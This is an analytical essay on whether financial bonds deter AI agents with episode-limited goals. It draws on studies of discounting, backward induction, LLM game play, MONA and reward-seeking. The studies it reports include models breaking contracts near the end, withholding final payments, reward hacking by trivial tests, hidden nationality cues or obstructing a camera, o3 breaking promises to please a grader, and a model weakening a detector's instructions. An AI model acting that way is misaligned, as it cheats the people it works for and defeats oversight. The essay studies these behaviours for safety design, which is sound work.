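*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep to a bounded goal. In the simplest task, a model had to hold a number near a target. At each step it chose how much to consume, which raised the number, and the number then changed randomly by between −5 and +3. The model earned a point for every unit it consumed, but at every step where the number was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points per unit of distance. Each model played ten games of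 100 steps and saw its full history and rewards. Both mostly succeeded, and their rare failures did not involve going far past the target.

Both models often failed when they had two independent numbers to manage. In one game, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers close to their targets for about 40 steps and then pushed one more than 200 above its target. In another, it kept increasing its consumption, and by step 99 one number was 10,984 above its target of 100. At that step the model earned 325 points for consuming and lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

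The models also struggled when they had to divide ten units per step between two goals, each of which brought less reward the more they had already collected for it. A penalty for imbalance made an even split the better strategy. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units for one goal and 154 for the other. A hint to balance the goals helped but did not prevent such failures.

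Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples and raw logs but no overall failure rates, so their paper doesn't show how often this happened. The failures also don't show that the models had insatiable wants, because overshooting lost them far more reward than it gained. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, as one explanation, that the models copied their own recent actions. If so, bonds might fail for a different reason, since a model that ignores a penalty it sees at every step might ignore a forfeiture too.

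The gambling experiments by Lee and colleagues come closer to testing whether reaching a target makes a model stop. The four closed models more often raised their targets after reaching them when the prompt had asked them to set a goal. In one game, GPT-4o mini had doubled its money to $200 and aimed for at least $500 to provide "a substantial buffer for future rounds". An agent with a maintenance goal would reason this way, although a model's stated reason may not be what drives its choice.

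Other agents seem to stop when they reach their action limit. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models answered questions with the help of a source that sometimes kept failing. When agents that knew their limit were allowed 16 actions instead of 8, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They called the failing source about twice as often and were no more successful. One model, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier if it had permission to answer without evidence. But when the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of the questions before getting any real result. The length of a search can therefore depend more on the limit than on what the agent has found. These agents had not met their goal, though, so the experiment does not show what they would do once they had.

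Developers commonly rely on such limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists turn limits, timeouts, retry limits and budgets, and warns that an agent without an effective limit can repeat the same loop indefinitely.

This is weak evidence about how common satiable behaviour is. The models were mostly small or old, the tasks were artificial, and none of the experiments gave a model that had reached its target a chance to break a rule with a bond at stake. The results suggest that setting a bounded target in a prompt does not reliably make an agent stop pursuing more, though a single simple target often works. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent with a finishable task is indifferent to money, or that it will respond to a forfeiture as a rational agent would. An agent that halts at its turn limit may still have had a use for its bond if it could have got the bond back before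 then.

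## How the end of an episode removes the weight of later losses

A turn limit only stops an agent from acting. If the agent's objective is also limited to the episode, the agent gives no weight to anything that happens after the episode ends, including the loss of its bond.

In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, this follows from how the objective adds rewards up. An agent with n steps left tries to maximise the average value of

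R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + … + γ^(n−1)Rn.

R1 is the reward at the next step, Rn is the reward at the last step, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A forfeiture one step after the end would be part of R(n+1), but the sum stops at Rn, so the forfeiture does not change it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) write in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's objective "does not go beyond the time limit".

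Pardo and colleagues designed small tasks to show how this affects an agent that knows how much time it has left. In the simplest, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but traps it in a state where it loses 1 at every later step. An agent that knows the time left learns to wait until the final step and then jump, so that the episode ends before the first penalty. An agent that doesn't know the time left can do no better than to keep waiting. If the jump were a theft and the penalty a forfeiture, only the agent that knew the deadline would steal.

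In another task, the risk of a crash matters less near the end of the episode. A car is in a queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. With one place left to move and plenty of time, the car should stay in the queue, since it will almost certainly reach the exit. With only one time step left, it should overtake, because a crash is then no worse than standing still.

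Similarly, a simulated hopping robot trained to cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, although it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

These agents were small networks trained for a single task, and whether training gives language models similar horizons is a separate question. Designers who use time limits only to give an agent varied practice can also add an estimate of the rewards it would have received after the limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopping robot this way on episodes of 200 steps, and it could keep going for at least a million. An agent with this objective could give weight to a forfeiture after the episode's end if the estimate included it.

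### A bond with a deadline

Suppose an agent's objective is its account balance when the episode ends. It gets its bond back just before then unless someone has caught it breaking the rules. It can steal an amount G now and keep the money even if caught. Someone will eventually discover the theft with probability p, but this takes time.

A simple assumption is that a theft that will eventually come to light is equally likely to do so on any day that it remains hidden. If the rate is λ per day, the average delay is 1/λ days, and the chance that detection comes within r days is 1 − e^(−λr). With r days left, the agent therefore expects to lose its bond before the close with probability p(1 − e^(−λr)). Putting this in place of p in the original condition, B ≥ G/p, gives

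B ≥ G/[p(1 − e^(−λr))].

The table shows the smallest sufficient bond when p = 0.8 and the average delay is 10 days, so that λ = 0.1.

| Time left | Chance of detection before the close | Smallest bond |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0.80 | 1.25G |
| 30 days | 0.76 | 1.3G |
| 10 days | 0.51 | 2.0G |
| 5 days | 0.31 | 3.2G |
| 1 day | 0.08 | 13G |
| 1 hour | 0.003 | 300G |
| None | 0 | No bond is large enough |

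The bond needed to deter a theft of $100 rises from $125 with no deadline to about $1,300 on the last day. Close to the end, halving the time left roughly doubles the bond needed.

A bond of fixed size therefore stops working at a predictable time. In this example, a bond of 2G deters the theft until about 9.8 days before the close, a bond of 10G until 1.3 days before, and a bond of 100G until three hours before. If the agent can steal at any time, it can wait until the bond stops working, so no bond is large enough to rule out the theft. Faster detection shortens the unprotected period, but only immediate detection removes it.

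The gradual rise comes from the assumption about delays. If an audit always took exactly ten days, a bond of 1.25G would be enough until ten days before the close, and after that no bond would be large enough.

### A refund that comes too late

The formula also assumes that an honest agent gets its bond back by the end of the episode. If the refund is due later, the bond is a sunk cost, because nothing the agent does can bring the money back in time. Even certain detection would then not deter a theft, as with the bond that settled the day after the bill was due.

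A late refund can also deter honest agents while still attracting ones that plan to steal. Suppose a job pays a fee of $50, gives the agent a chance to steal $100, and requires a bond of $125 that is returned a day after the agent's episode closes. By its own measure, the agent would end up $75 worse off doing the job honestly than turning it down, but $25 better off if it stole. It would therefore take the job only if it planned to steal. A bond of more than $150 would make it turn down the job in either case, which would prevent the theft but leave the work undone.

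PACT's one-hour challenge window creates a similar gap between payment and refund. A seller whose episode ended at payment would treat the $18 bond in the sample contract as a fee for receiving the $180 price.

### Discounting instead of a cut-off

Many agents give later losses less weight without ignoring them. Suppose an agent has no deadline but multiplies the value of money by γ for each day it has to wait. If the bond settles in d days, losing it costs the agent γ^d × B in today's terms, and the condition becomes

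B ≥ G/(pγ^d).

At γ = 0.99 a day and p = 0.8, the bond has to be about 1.7G for a 30-day delay and about 49G for a year. Both are larger than the 1.25G needed without a delay, but some finite bond is always enough. The required bond depends on how long settlement takes, not on how close the agent is to any endpoint, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for a better moment to steal.

A finite bond may still be impractical, because locking up money is costly for an honest agent too. With the 30-day bond, this cost is about 0.44G, so the agent would want a fee of at least that much to take the job. With the one-year bond, the cost is nearly 48G, and a job that pays so much more than the agent could steal from it would be unusual. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a mathematical model of markets for AI agents, describes the same trade-off, in which a larger stake can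 reduce the incentive to cheat but make honest work more expensive.

The length of a time step also matters. In reinforcement learning, the discount usually applies at each step, and a step may be very short. If γ is 0.99 and a step takes one minute, a refund due in 24 hours is 1,440 steps away, and the smallest sufficient bond is about 2.4 million times G. This agent has no strict deadline, but a bond that settles the next day would deter it no better than it would deter an agent whose deadline comes before then.

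### The last-period problem

An agent that misbehaves may lose future business as well as its bond. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as a kind of capital. An agent with a good record attracts more work, and it weighs the value of that work against what it could gain by cheating once and starting again under a new identity. The result depends partly on how much the agent discounts the future.

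Suppose a good reputation earns an agent $2 a day. If it discounts by 1% a day and expects the income to continue indefinitely, all its future earnings are worth $198 to it. If it does not discount but has only three more days of work, they are worth $6. On its last day they are worth nothing, so it has no reason to protect its reputation (the last-period problem).

The problem can spread to earlier periods. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) includes a short proof for a game in which a player can repeatedly give up some of its own payoff to help someone else. The proof starts from the last step, where helping lowers the player's payoff and cannot bring it any later benefit, so a self-interested player refuses. At the step before, everyone can work out that nobody will help at the last step whatever happens now, so helping now cannot earn a later reward and the player refuses again. The same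 reasoning, called backward induction, applies at every earlier step. It implies that self-interested players who all know when the game will end should never cooperate.

The conclusion requires the players to care only about their own payoffs, reason correctly, and expect the others to do the same. David Kreps and colleagues showed in a 1982 paper that a little doubt about this can be enough to sustain cooperation for a while. If my partner might be someone who always returns a favour, I have a reason to keep doing favours until near the end.

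The end of an episode weakens a bond less than it weakens a reputation. A threat to withdraw future business works only if the other party will have a reason to carry it out, and backward induction removes that reason. Forfeiture needs only a rule and someone to enforce it. If a bond settles before the episode ends, it can still deter a month before the last day, even though it will not deter on the last day itself. In the example with an average detection delay of 10 days, a bond of 2G still deters when 30 days remain, although a reputation might already have no value to a fully rational agent.

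### Why an uncertain end helps

Backward induction needs a known last step to start from. The prisoner's dilemma shows what changes without one. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

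Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that a player's partner will cooperate until the player defects and then never again. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) on average. Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. The expected number of remaining rounds is the same after every round, so the temptation to defect does not grow as the game goes on.

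The same is true of a bond. Suppose the episode could end at any moment, with five days left on average, and detection again takes 10 days on average. A theft that would eventually be detected then has a one-in-three chance of being detected before the episode ends. With p = 0.8, the required bond is 3.75G. This is slightly more than the 3.2G needed with exactly five days left, but it stays constant for as long as the episode lasts, so random endings are also a possible design tool.

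### How people behave near a known end

In an experiment the economist Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005, some players knew exactly how many rounds they would play, while others knew only the probability of another round. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) report his results in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, alongside their own tests of language models. Players cooperated 21% of the time when they knew there would be four rounds, and 38% of the time when the game ended at random after an average of four. When the known or average length was two rounds, the figures were 10% and 27%. When the game was certain to last only one round, the way the experimenters described the ending made almost no difference to cooperation.

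However, people do not behave as backward induction predicts the first time they play. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combined data on 340 people from five earlier experiments with a new experiment at New York University. In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. Each game lasted either four or eight rounds, and the players knew which. The experiment used two sets of payoffs, one of which made cooperation harder to sustain.

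In the eight-round game with the easier payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% as players gained experience over the session, while last-round cooperation fell. The decline then spread slowly to earlier rounds. In the long games, cooperation at first lasted about six rounds, but by the end of the session it lasted only four or five.

Embrey and colleagues explain this by the strategy players learned, which was to cooperate until a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and then defect until the end. The best response to a partner who plans to start defecting in round seven is to start in round six, so each player has a reason to move a little earlier. Players were learning backward induction one step at a time. Even after 30 games, defection had not moved back to the first round, and simulations based on the players' behaviour suggested that some cooperation could survive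 for much longer when the payoffs favoured it.

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it, although a common explanation is that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by choosing payoffs so that, by their measure, cooperation was equally attractive in an eight-round game with the harder payoffs and a four-round game with the easier ones. First-round cooperation was statistically the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%. This suggests that better reasoning by AI agents might not be enough to make cooperation collapse at the start of a long relationship, although it could make the collapse near the end come sooner.

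Outside the laboratory, elected officials in their last term are a natural comparison. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so a mayor in a second term cannot win a third straight away. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audits and found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% fewer resources than those who could not. The audits came from an anti-corruption programme that selects municipalities at random, according to IDP's *Brazilian electoral system*, so auditors are unlikely to have looked harder at one group.

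Equivalently, mayors in their last term misappropriated about 37% more than first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan also report that the gap was larger in places with less access to information. The comparison is an imperfect test of how a shorter horizon affects behavior, because second-term mayors have more experience in office and have already won an election as incumbents. They also still have things to lose, such as their liberty or a later career. The result is therefore best read as the effect of removing one future penalty but not others. An agent with an episode-limited objective, by contrast, gives no weight to any penalty that falls after the episode ends.

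### How language models behave near a known end

Zheng and colleagues had six models from 2024 and 2025 play Dal Bó's game. On average, the models resembled the human players, cooperating 24% of the time when the game had a known length of four rounds and 38% when it ended at random but had the same expected length. Individual models differed widely. With a random end, cooperation rose from 31% to 99% for Claude 3.5 and from 41% to 66% for Claude 3.7, but fell for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The other two models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly cooperated in either case.

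The wording of the prompt also seems to have influenced the models more than the chance of another round. Claude 3.5 cooperated 38% of the time when the prompt described a one-round game, but it always cooperated when the prompt said the game would continue with a probability of zero, even though the two games are the same. A model that reacts this way to any mention of a possible future is not calculating what it stands to lose.

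Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found one model that did respond to the chance of a match ending. They ran tournaments in which language models played against each other and ten simple programs, and each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The models knew this chance, and the payoffs were the same as in the example above, so cooperation could be worthwhile at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time at 10%, 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated between 87% and 96% of the time in all three conditions, and most often at 75%.

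The drop to 2% probably overstates Gemini's sensitivity to the horizon. Successful players multiplied between phases of the tournament, and nearly all the survivors in the 75% condition were players that opened by defecting, so Gemini was also responding to hostile opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. However, the models' written reasons often mentioned the time horizon, and this reasoning appeared to influence their choices.

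None of those matches had a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that they would play exactly ten. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the models behaved in three quite different ways:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Up to round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | Gradual decline | 56–57% |
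| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | Above 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro behaved as if it valued its partner's cooperation only while it could still benefit from it. A designer who watched only the first nine rounds would have seen a fairly cooperative model and missed how it differed from Claude in the tenth.

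The decline in Claude's cooperation may have had little to do with the approaching end of the game. The newest models played only against programmed opponents, some of which always defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves but after only 4.5% of their defections, so retaliation could explain much of the decline. Retaliation is a poor explanation for Gemini's sudden drop to zero. Each of these models also played each game only once against each opponent, which is a larger weakness in the evidence.

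If knowledge of the end causes the drop, hiding the end should prevent it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes prisoner's dilemmas that always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts showed only the current round number, not when the game would stop. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The models and games differed from those in Affonso's study, so the contrast is only suggestive.

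A model also has to be able to use what it knows about the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a relatively small model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed more tokens in a game with a random end than in one with a known end. But when the prompt made the final round explicit, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. It seems to have recognised which kind of game it was in without working backwards from the end. Affonso's results suggest that some larger models do at least the last step of that reasoning.

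A single sentence can also affect how far ahead a model looks. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *SODE* that small reasoning models tended to go for immediate points in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them more willing to cooperate with partners who also cooperated. The operator therefore partly sets such a model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

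A test with contracts is closer to the kind of job that might require a bond. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their own results and had them act as the customer or the supplier in an 11-week catering contract, with payments and deliveries in alternating weeks. Their opponents included a program that kept to the contract for as long as the other side did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games with this program, typically by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. Until then, missing a payment could have meant losing later deliveries. This strategy left it with about 366 units of value, compared with 344 for a customer that honoured the contract.

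Suppliers also broke contracts, in 16% to 42% of games depending on the model. In one example, Claude Opus 5 made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped on purpose, reasoning that it would lose less by giving up those payments. The payments worked like a bond that shrank each week until it was too small to deter a breach.

The contract was the models' whole task, and their instructions gave them no reason to care about anything after week 11, so the breaches do not necessarily mean that the models were short-sighted by nature. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or gave them institutional incentives such as the prospect of repeated dealings, breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games. The experiment shows that recent models can act on an episode-limited objective when their instructions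 give them one, and that a sentence about the future can restore much of the deterrent.

Misconduct does not always increase as an end approaches. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, which would leave them at roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. Li and colleagues had expected the odds to rise, partly because people tend to defect near a known end.

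The decline also appeared within individual agents' records, so it was not just the result of the worst agents going bankrupt and dropping out. It is evidence against a steady slide into misconduct over a long task, but weaker evidence about the last few days. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, many of which may have been mistakes, and an agent can cheat at the end without sending an email. A trend fitted across the whole year could also miss a short burst of misconduct just before the close, which is when the deadline formula predicts that a bond would fail.

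## Whether training on short episodes produces agents that ignore what comes after

The deadline formula applies to an agent whose goals stop when the episode ends. Developers cannot write such a goal directly into a language model. They choose a scoring rule, and training adjusts the model until it scores well. A rule that covers one task at a time might produce an agent with no goals beyond the task, or one whose goals still give it a reason to avoid losing its bond next week.

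### What training can and cannot correct

Suppose a developer trains a trading agent on one-hour tasks and scores it on its account balance at the end of each hour. Any bond settles the next morning. One version of the model gives no weight to forfeiting the bond, and another gives it some weight. Both make the same trades and get the same score unless they have a chance to cheat. When an hour offers a $100 fraud, the version that gives forfeiture no weight takes the money and scores higher, so training shifts the model towards ignoring forfeiture.

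The strength of this push depends on how often tasks offer a chance to commit the fraud. If one task in 1,000 does, caring about the bond costs an average of 10 cents a task. If none does, caring costs nothing and can survive any amount of training. Training doesn't directly push an indifferent model to start caring in either case, because nothing that happens the next morning changes a score.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, that a model trained on short episodes could still learn to care about what happens after them. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes could learn to want coins for only those ten minutes or for all time, and both goals might earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution. Some people care about their effects on the world a trillion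 years from now, even though evolution has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected people for those effects.

A model might acquire a longer horizon than its training enforces because a goal with no end date may be simpler than one that stops at a set time, and training may favour simpler goals. Language models also learn from text by people who make long-term plans, and can make such plans themselves when they imitate those people.

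Some developers will want an agent with a long horizon. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants an agent to maximise the company's profit over a year. The company cannot wait a year after every action to see its effect, so it might reward actions that look likely to raise profit later. If this works, the agent cares about next year's profit even though no reward depended on it. The agent could instead learn to impress whoever gives the reward.

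Longer episodes may have a similar effect. An agent trained on month-long tasks would get used to thinking about distant consequences, and Carlsmith suspects this would make it somewhat more likely to care about what happens after the month ends. He admits this is partly a hazy intuition, and he doubts that "five minutes" is a meaningfully simpler limit for a model to learn than "a month".

### Two senses of "episode"

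Developers can also misjudge the horizon that training enforces. Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for whatever unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training actually punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period cannot exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything later. It may be much shorter than six months, but it may also be longer than the intuitive episode.

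Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Developers who call each day an episode might expect the agent to take the point. But an agent that always gave would receive 10 points a day from the previous day's agent, so training might seem certain to favour giving.

Whether training on short episodes produces agents that ignore what comes after depends on the learning algorithm. A plain policy-gradient method makes an action more likely when the reward in the same episode is high, so an agent trained this way learns to take the point. Yesterday's gift arrives whatever the agent does today, so taking always earns 1 point more that day than giving. The incentivized episode is therefore one day long, the same as the intuitive episode.

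Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, can behave differently. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) tested it on a choice of this kind, with the algorithm set to ignore rewards from later episodes. Carlsmith reproduces the results for five agents, of which three learned to defect and two cooperated almost 90% of the time.

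A likely explanation is that the algorithm credits today's action with the reward from yesterday's gift. With Carlsmith's payoffs, an agent that usually gives gets 10 points on most days when it gives. An occasional day of taking earns 11, but if taking becomes a habit, the agent earns only 1 a day. Its estimate for taking then falls below its estimate for giving, and it goes back to giving even though its objective does not include tomorrow's reward.

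Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learning algorithm would not lead the agent to discover it. A late forfeiture is a present incentive that should be hidden under a short-sighted algorithm. It can be hard to tell a hidden incentive from one the agent has not learned to follow, so they used very simple environments in which an agent would almost certainly follow any incentive it could discover.

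They also found that a form of population-based training, which trains many agents and copies the more successful ones, selected for cooperation across episodes. Developers do something similar when they compare several training runs and keep the best model, although this probably has a weaker effect than the updates within each run.

These experiments used simple learners. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, so the agents that took the point are probably the better guide to how language models would behave. But a bond designer still cannot infer a model's horizon from the length of its training tasks. If each task began with the balance left by the last one, an overnight forfeiture would lower the next task's score. A plain policy gradient would not count that loss against the theft. But a developer who kept whichever model had the highest balance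 after 100 tasks would be selecting for models that avoided forfeiture.

### A button that costs the next episode

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI agents, describes a situation that closely resembles late forfeiture. An agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. If pressing the button represents a theft, the agent gains 1 point, is certain to be caught, and forfeits a bond worth 10. That bond would easily deter an agent that counted the points from both episodes.

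An agent that counts only the current episode has a different calculation. Its score also depends on whether its predecessor pressed:

| Agent's choice | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | +1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Pressing earns 1 point more in either case, so the agent presses. If every agent does this, all but the first score −9, when they could all have scored 0.

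The essay gives a reason why such agents might still refrain. Agents in successive episodes are near copies and know it, so each can treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did. An agent scores 0 if both refrain and −9 if both press, so refraining looks better even to an agent that cares nothing about the future.

The copies do not have to match perfectly. Suppose the agent believes that its predecessor made the same choice with probability q. Refraining is then worth −10(1 − q) on average and pressing is worth 1 − 10q, so refraining is at least as good when q is 0.55 or more. For a bond of B that the agent loses with probability p after stealing G, the condition is

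q ≥ 1/2 + G/(2pB).

With p = 0.8 and G = $100, the ordinary minimum bond of $125 works only if the match is certain (q = 1). A $250 bond requires q to be at least 0.75, and a $1,000 bond requires at least about 0.56. A larger bond can therefore restore some deterrence for an agent with no interest in later episodes, provided that each forfeiture is deducted from what the next agent counts.

This argument applies only to an agent that treats its choice as evidence about a decision already made. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause would still press the button. A commenter on the essay also expects policy-gradient training to remove this kind of cooperation from reward-seeking agents, since pressing scores higher in both columns of the table. For that to happen, training must include enough situations like the button. Once training has stopped, no further updates will correct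 an agent that starts to reason this way.

Uncertainty about time can have the same effect as correlation. In another version of the example, pressing takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in won't press if it thinks the chance that it is already past that point is more than 10%. An agent unsure whether it is in training or in real use might be cautious for a similar reason.

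The essay treats refraining as the worrying behaviour, because an AI faking good behaviour in training would also give up reward now to gain later. It warns that an agent trained on short-term rewards may still consider the long term. A short horizon also does not determine what the agent wants within it. If the agent's immediate goal were not to press the button, it would refrain without giving any weight to the next episode.

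### Training one step at a time

A developer can make the enforced horizon even shorter than a task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces a way to do this to prevent what it calls multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In the multi-step form, an early action that may look harmless sets up a later reward.

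MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps only the first reward in the sum that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises and replaces the rest with a judgment. The agent acts, and an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to. The training objective for that action is

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

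The agent then takes its next action and gets a separate score, which never affects the first. It can still learn to make useful long-term plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer rather than from the results of earlier attempts.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was scored on those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

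In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but questioned identical figures for an English one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its decisions.

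The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a block in the hole. The agent could collect the reward twice by obstructing the camera's view and pushing in two blocks. A fully short-sighted agent did not learn this trick, but agents optimised over more steps did. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's judgments less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

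The grid gives the clearest evidence that the horizon used in training can determine whether an agent gives something up now for a later gain. But that agent got all its goals from training, whereas a language model already has habits learned from human text. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and they measured whether a model learned to set up a reward in the second step, not whether it cared about anything after the task.

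Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for long-term schemes but does not guarantee that an agent will avoid them. If developers give a model a strong character, it may pursue such schemes even though its reinforcement learning never encouraged them. MONA also does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step, and it probably reduces performance somewhat, since an agent cannot learn a brilliant plan if its overseer does not see the plan's value. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

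The method can also fail if the overseer scores a step by actually running the step that follows. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the approval score was based on its decision. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, because the outcome of the second step again affected the score for the first. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode had grown to include both steps.

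An agent trained with MONA might still avoid forfeitures if its overseer disapproved of actions that risked the bond. The agent would then be following the overseer's estimate of the loss, and a larger bond would deter it more only if the overseer took the bond's size into account during training.

### Reward for this episode or for every copy

Some models may come to want reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward seeker wants a high reward only in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward seeker wants reward across many episodes for a wider self, such as all copies of its weights. The two behave alike whenever one episode cannot affect another, so ordinary training may not distinguish between them.

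A model's sense of self could affect whether it starts out wanting reward only in the current episode or in other episodes too. Most text about AI refers to a model as a single named entity, and developers often try to give all its copies the same character. A model that begins to pursue reward after learning to see itself this way may want reward for all of its copies. A model that researchers deliberately trained to reward-hack provides a little evidence of this. When asked to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector, it reasoned about how to weaken them, although nobody would use the detector on that episode.

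When episodes affect one another, training works against goals that extend beyond a single episode. For example, developers can train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating in an earlier task. A model that seeks reward beyond the current episode might keep quiet so that the developers do not fix the loophole, but it would then lose reward in the confession episode. Similarly, if several copies work on shared code and each is scored on its own part, a copy that spends time helping the others scores lower. Current training mostly keeps episodes separate, so this pressure may be weak for now.

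Under this pressure, a model's goal could shrink to the current episode, or the model could learn to protect its goal by earning full reward now so that training doesn't change it. Shrinking may be easier, because the original and narrower goals are both about reward and differ only in whose reward counts. Protecting the goal takes planning, and the model would also have to resist frequent chances to help its other copies. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would have less trouble protecting its goal, since it would rarely see a chance to make them during training.

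Developers' choice of which models to release, by contrast, favors goals that extend beyond the episode. A model that wants its copies to keep earning reward has a reason to behave well in safety tests. A model that seeks reward only within the current episode gains nothing from being released, so it has no reason to hide its faults to get released. Goals can also change after release, when most testing is over. If copies leave notes for one another, a goal that extends beyond the episode could spread among them.

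A tentative 2026 forecast based on these considerations covers models released in the near future that seek reward for its own sake. It gives a 55% chance to on-episode reward seekers, 25% to beyond-episode reward seekers that protect their goals, and 20% to those that do not. The main reasons for favouring on-episode reward seekers are that near-future models will probably be poor at protecting their goals, their sense of self seems easy to change, and some training episodes will probably interact. According to the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, as if it identified with that one conversation.

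On these figures, a penalty after the episode could matter to at most 45% of such models, and even to them a lost bond matters only if it reduces reward in some episode. If a beyond-episode reward seeker's later copies get the same scores with or without the money, the agent has no more reason to protect the bond than an on-episode reward seeker does. A monetary bond can therefore fail to deter this agent, however far ahead the agent looks, for the same reason it failed to deter the agent that wanted a benchmark score.

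### What current models reveal about their horizons

The forecast is about models that seek reward, and direct evidence now shows that training can make a model do so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They gave each version false beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents. They taught one copy that its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and they taught another copy the reverse.

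They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also sided with the grader more on harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks.

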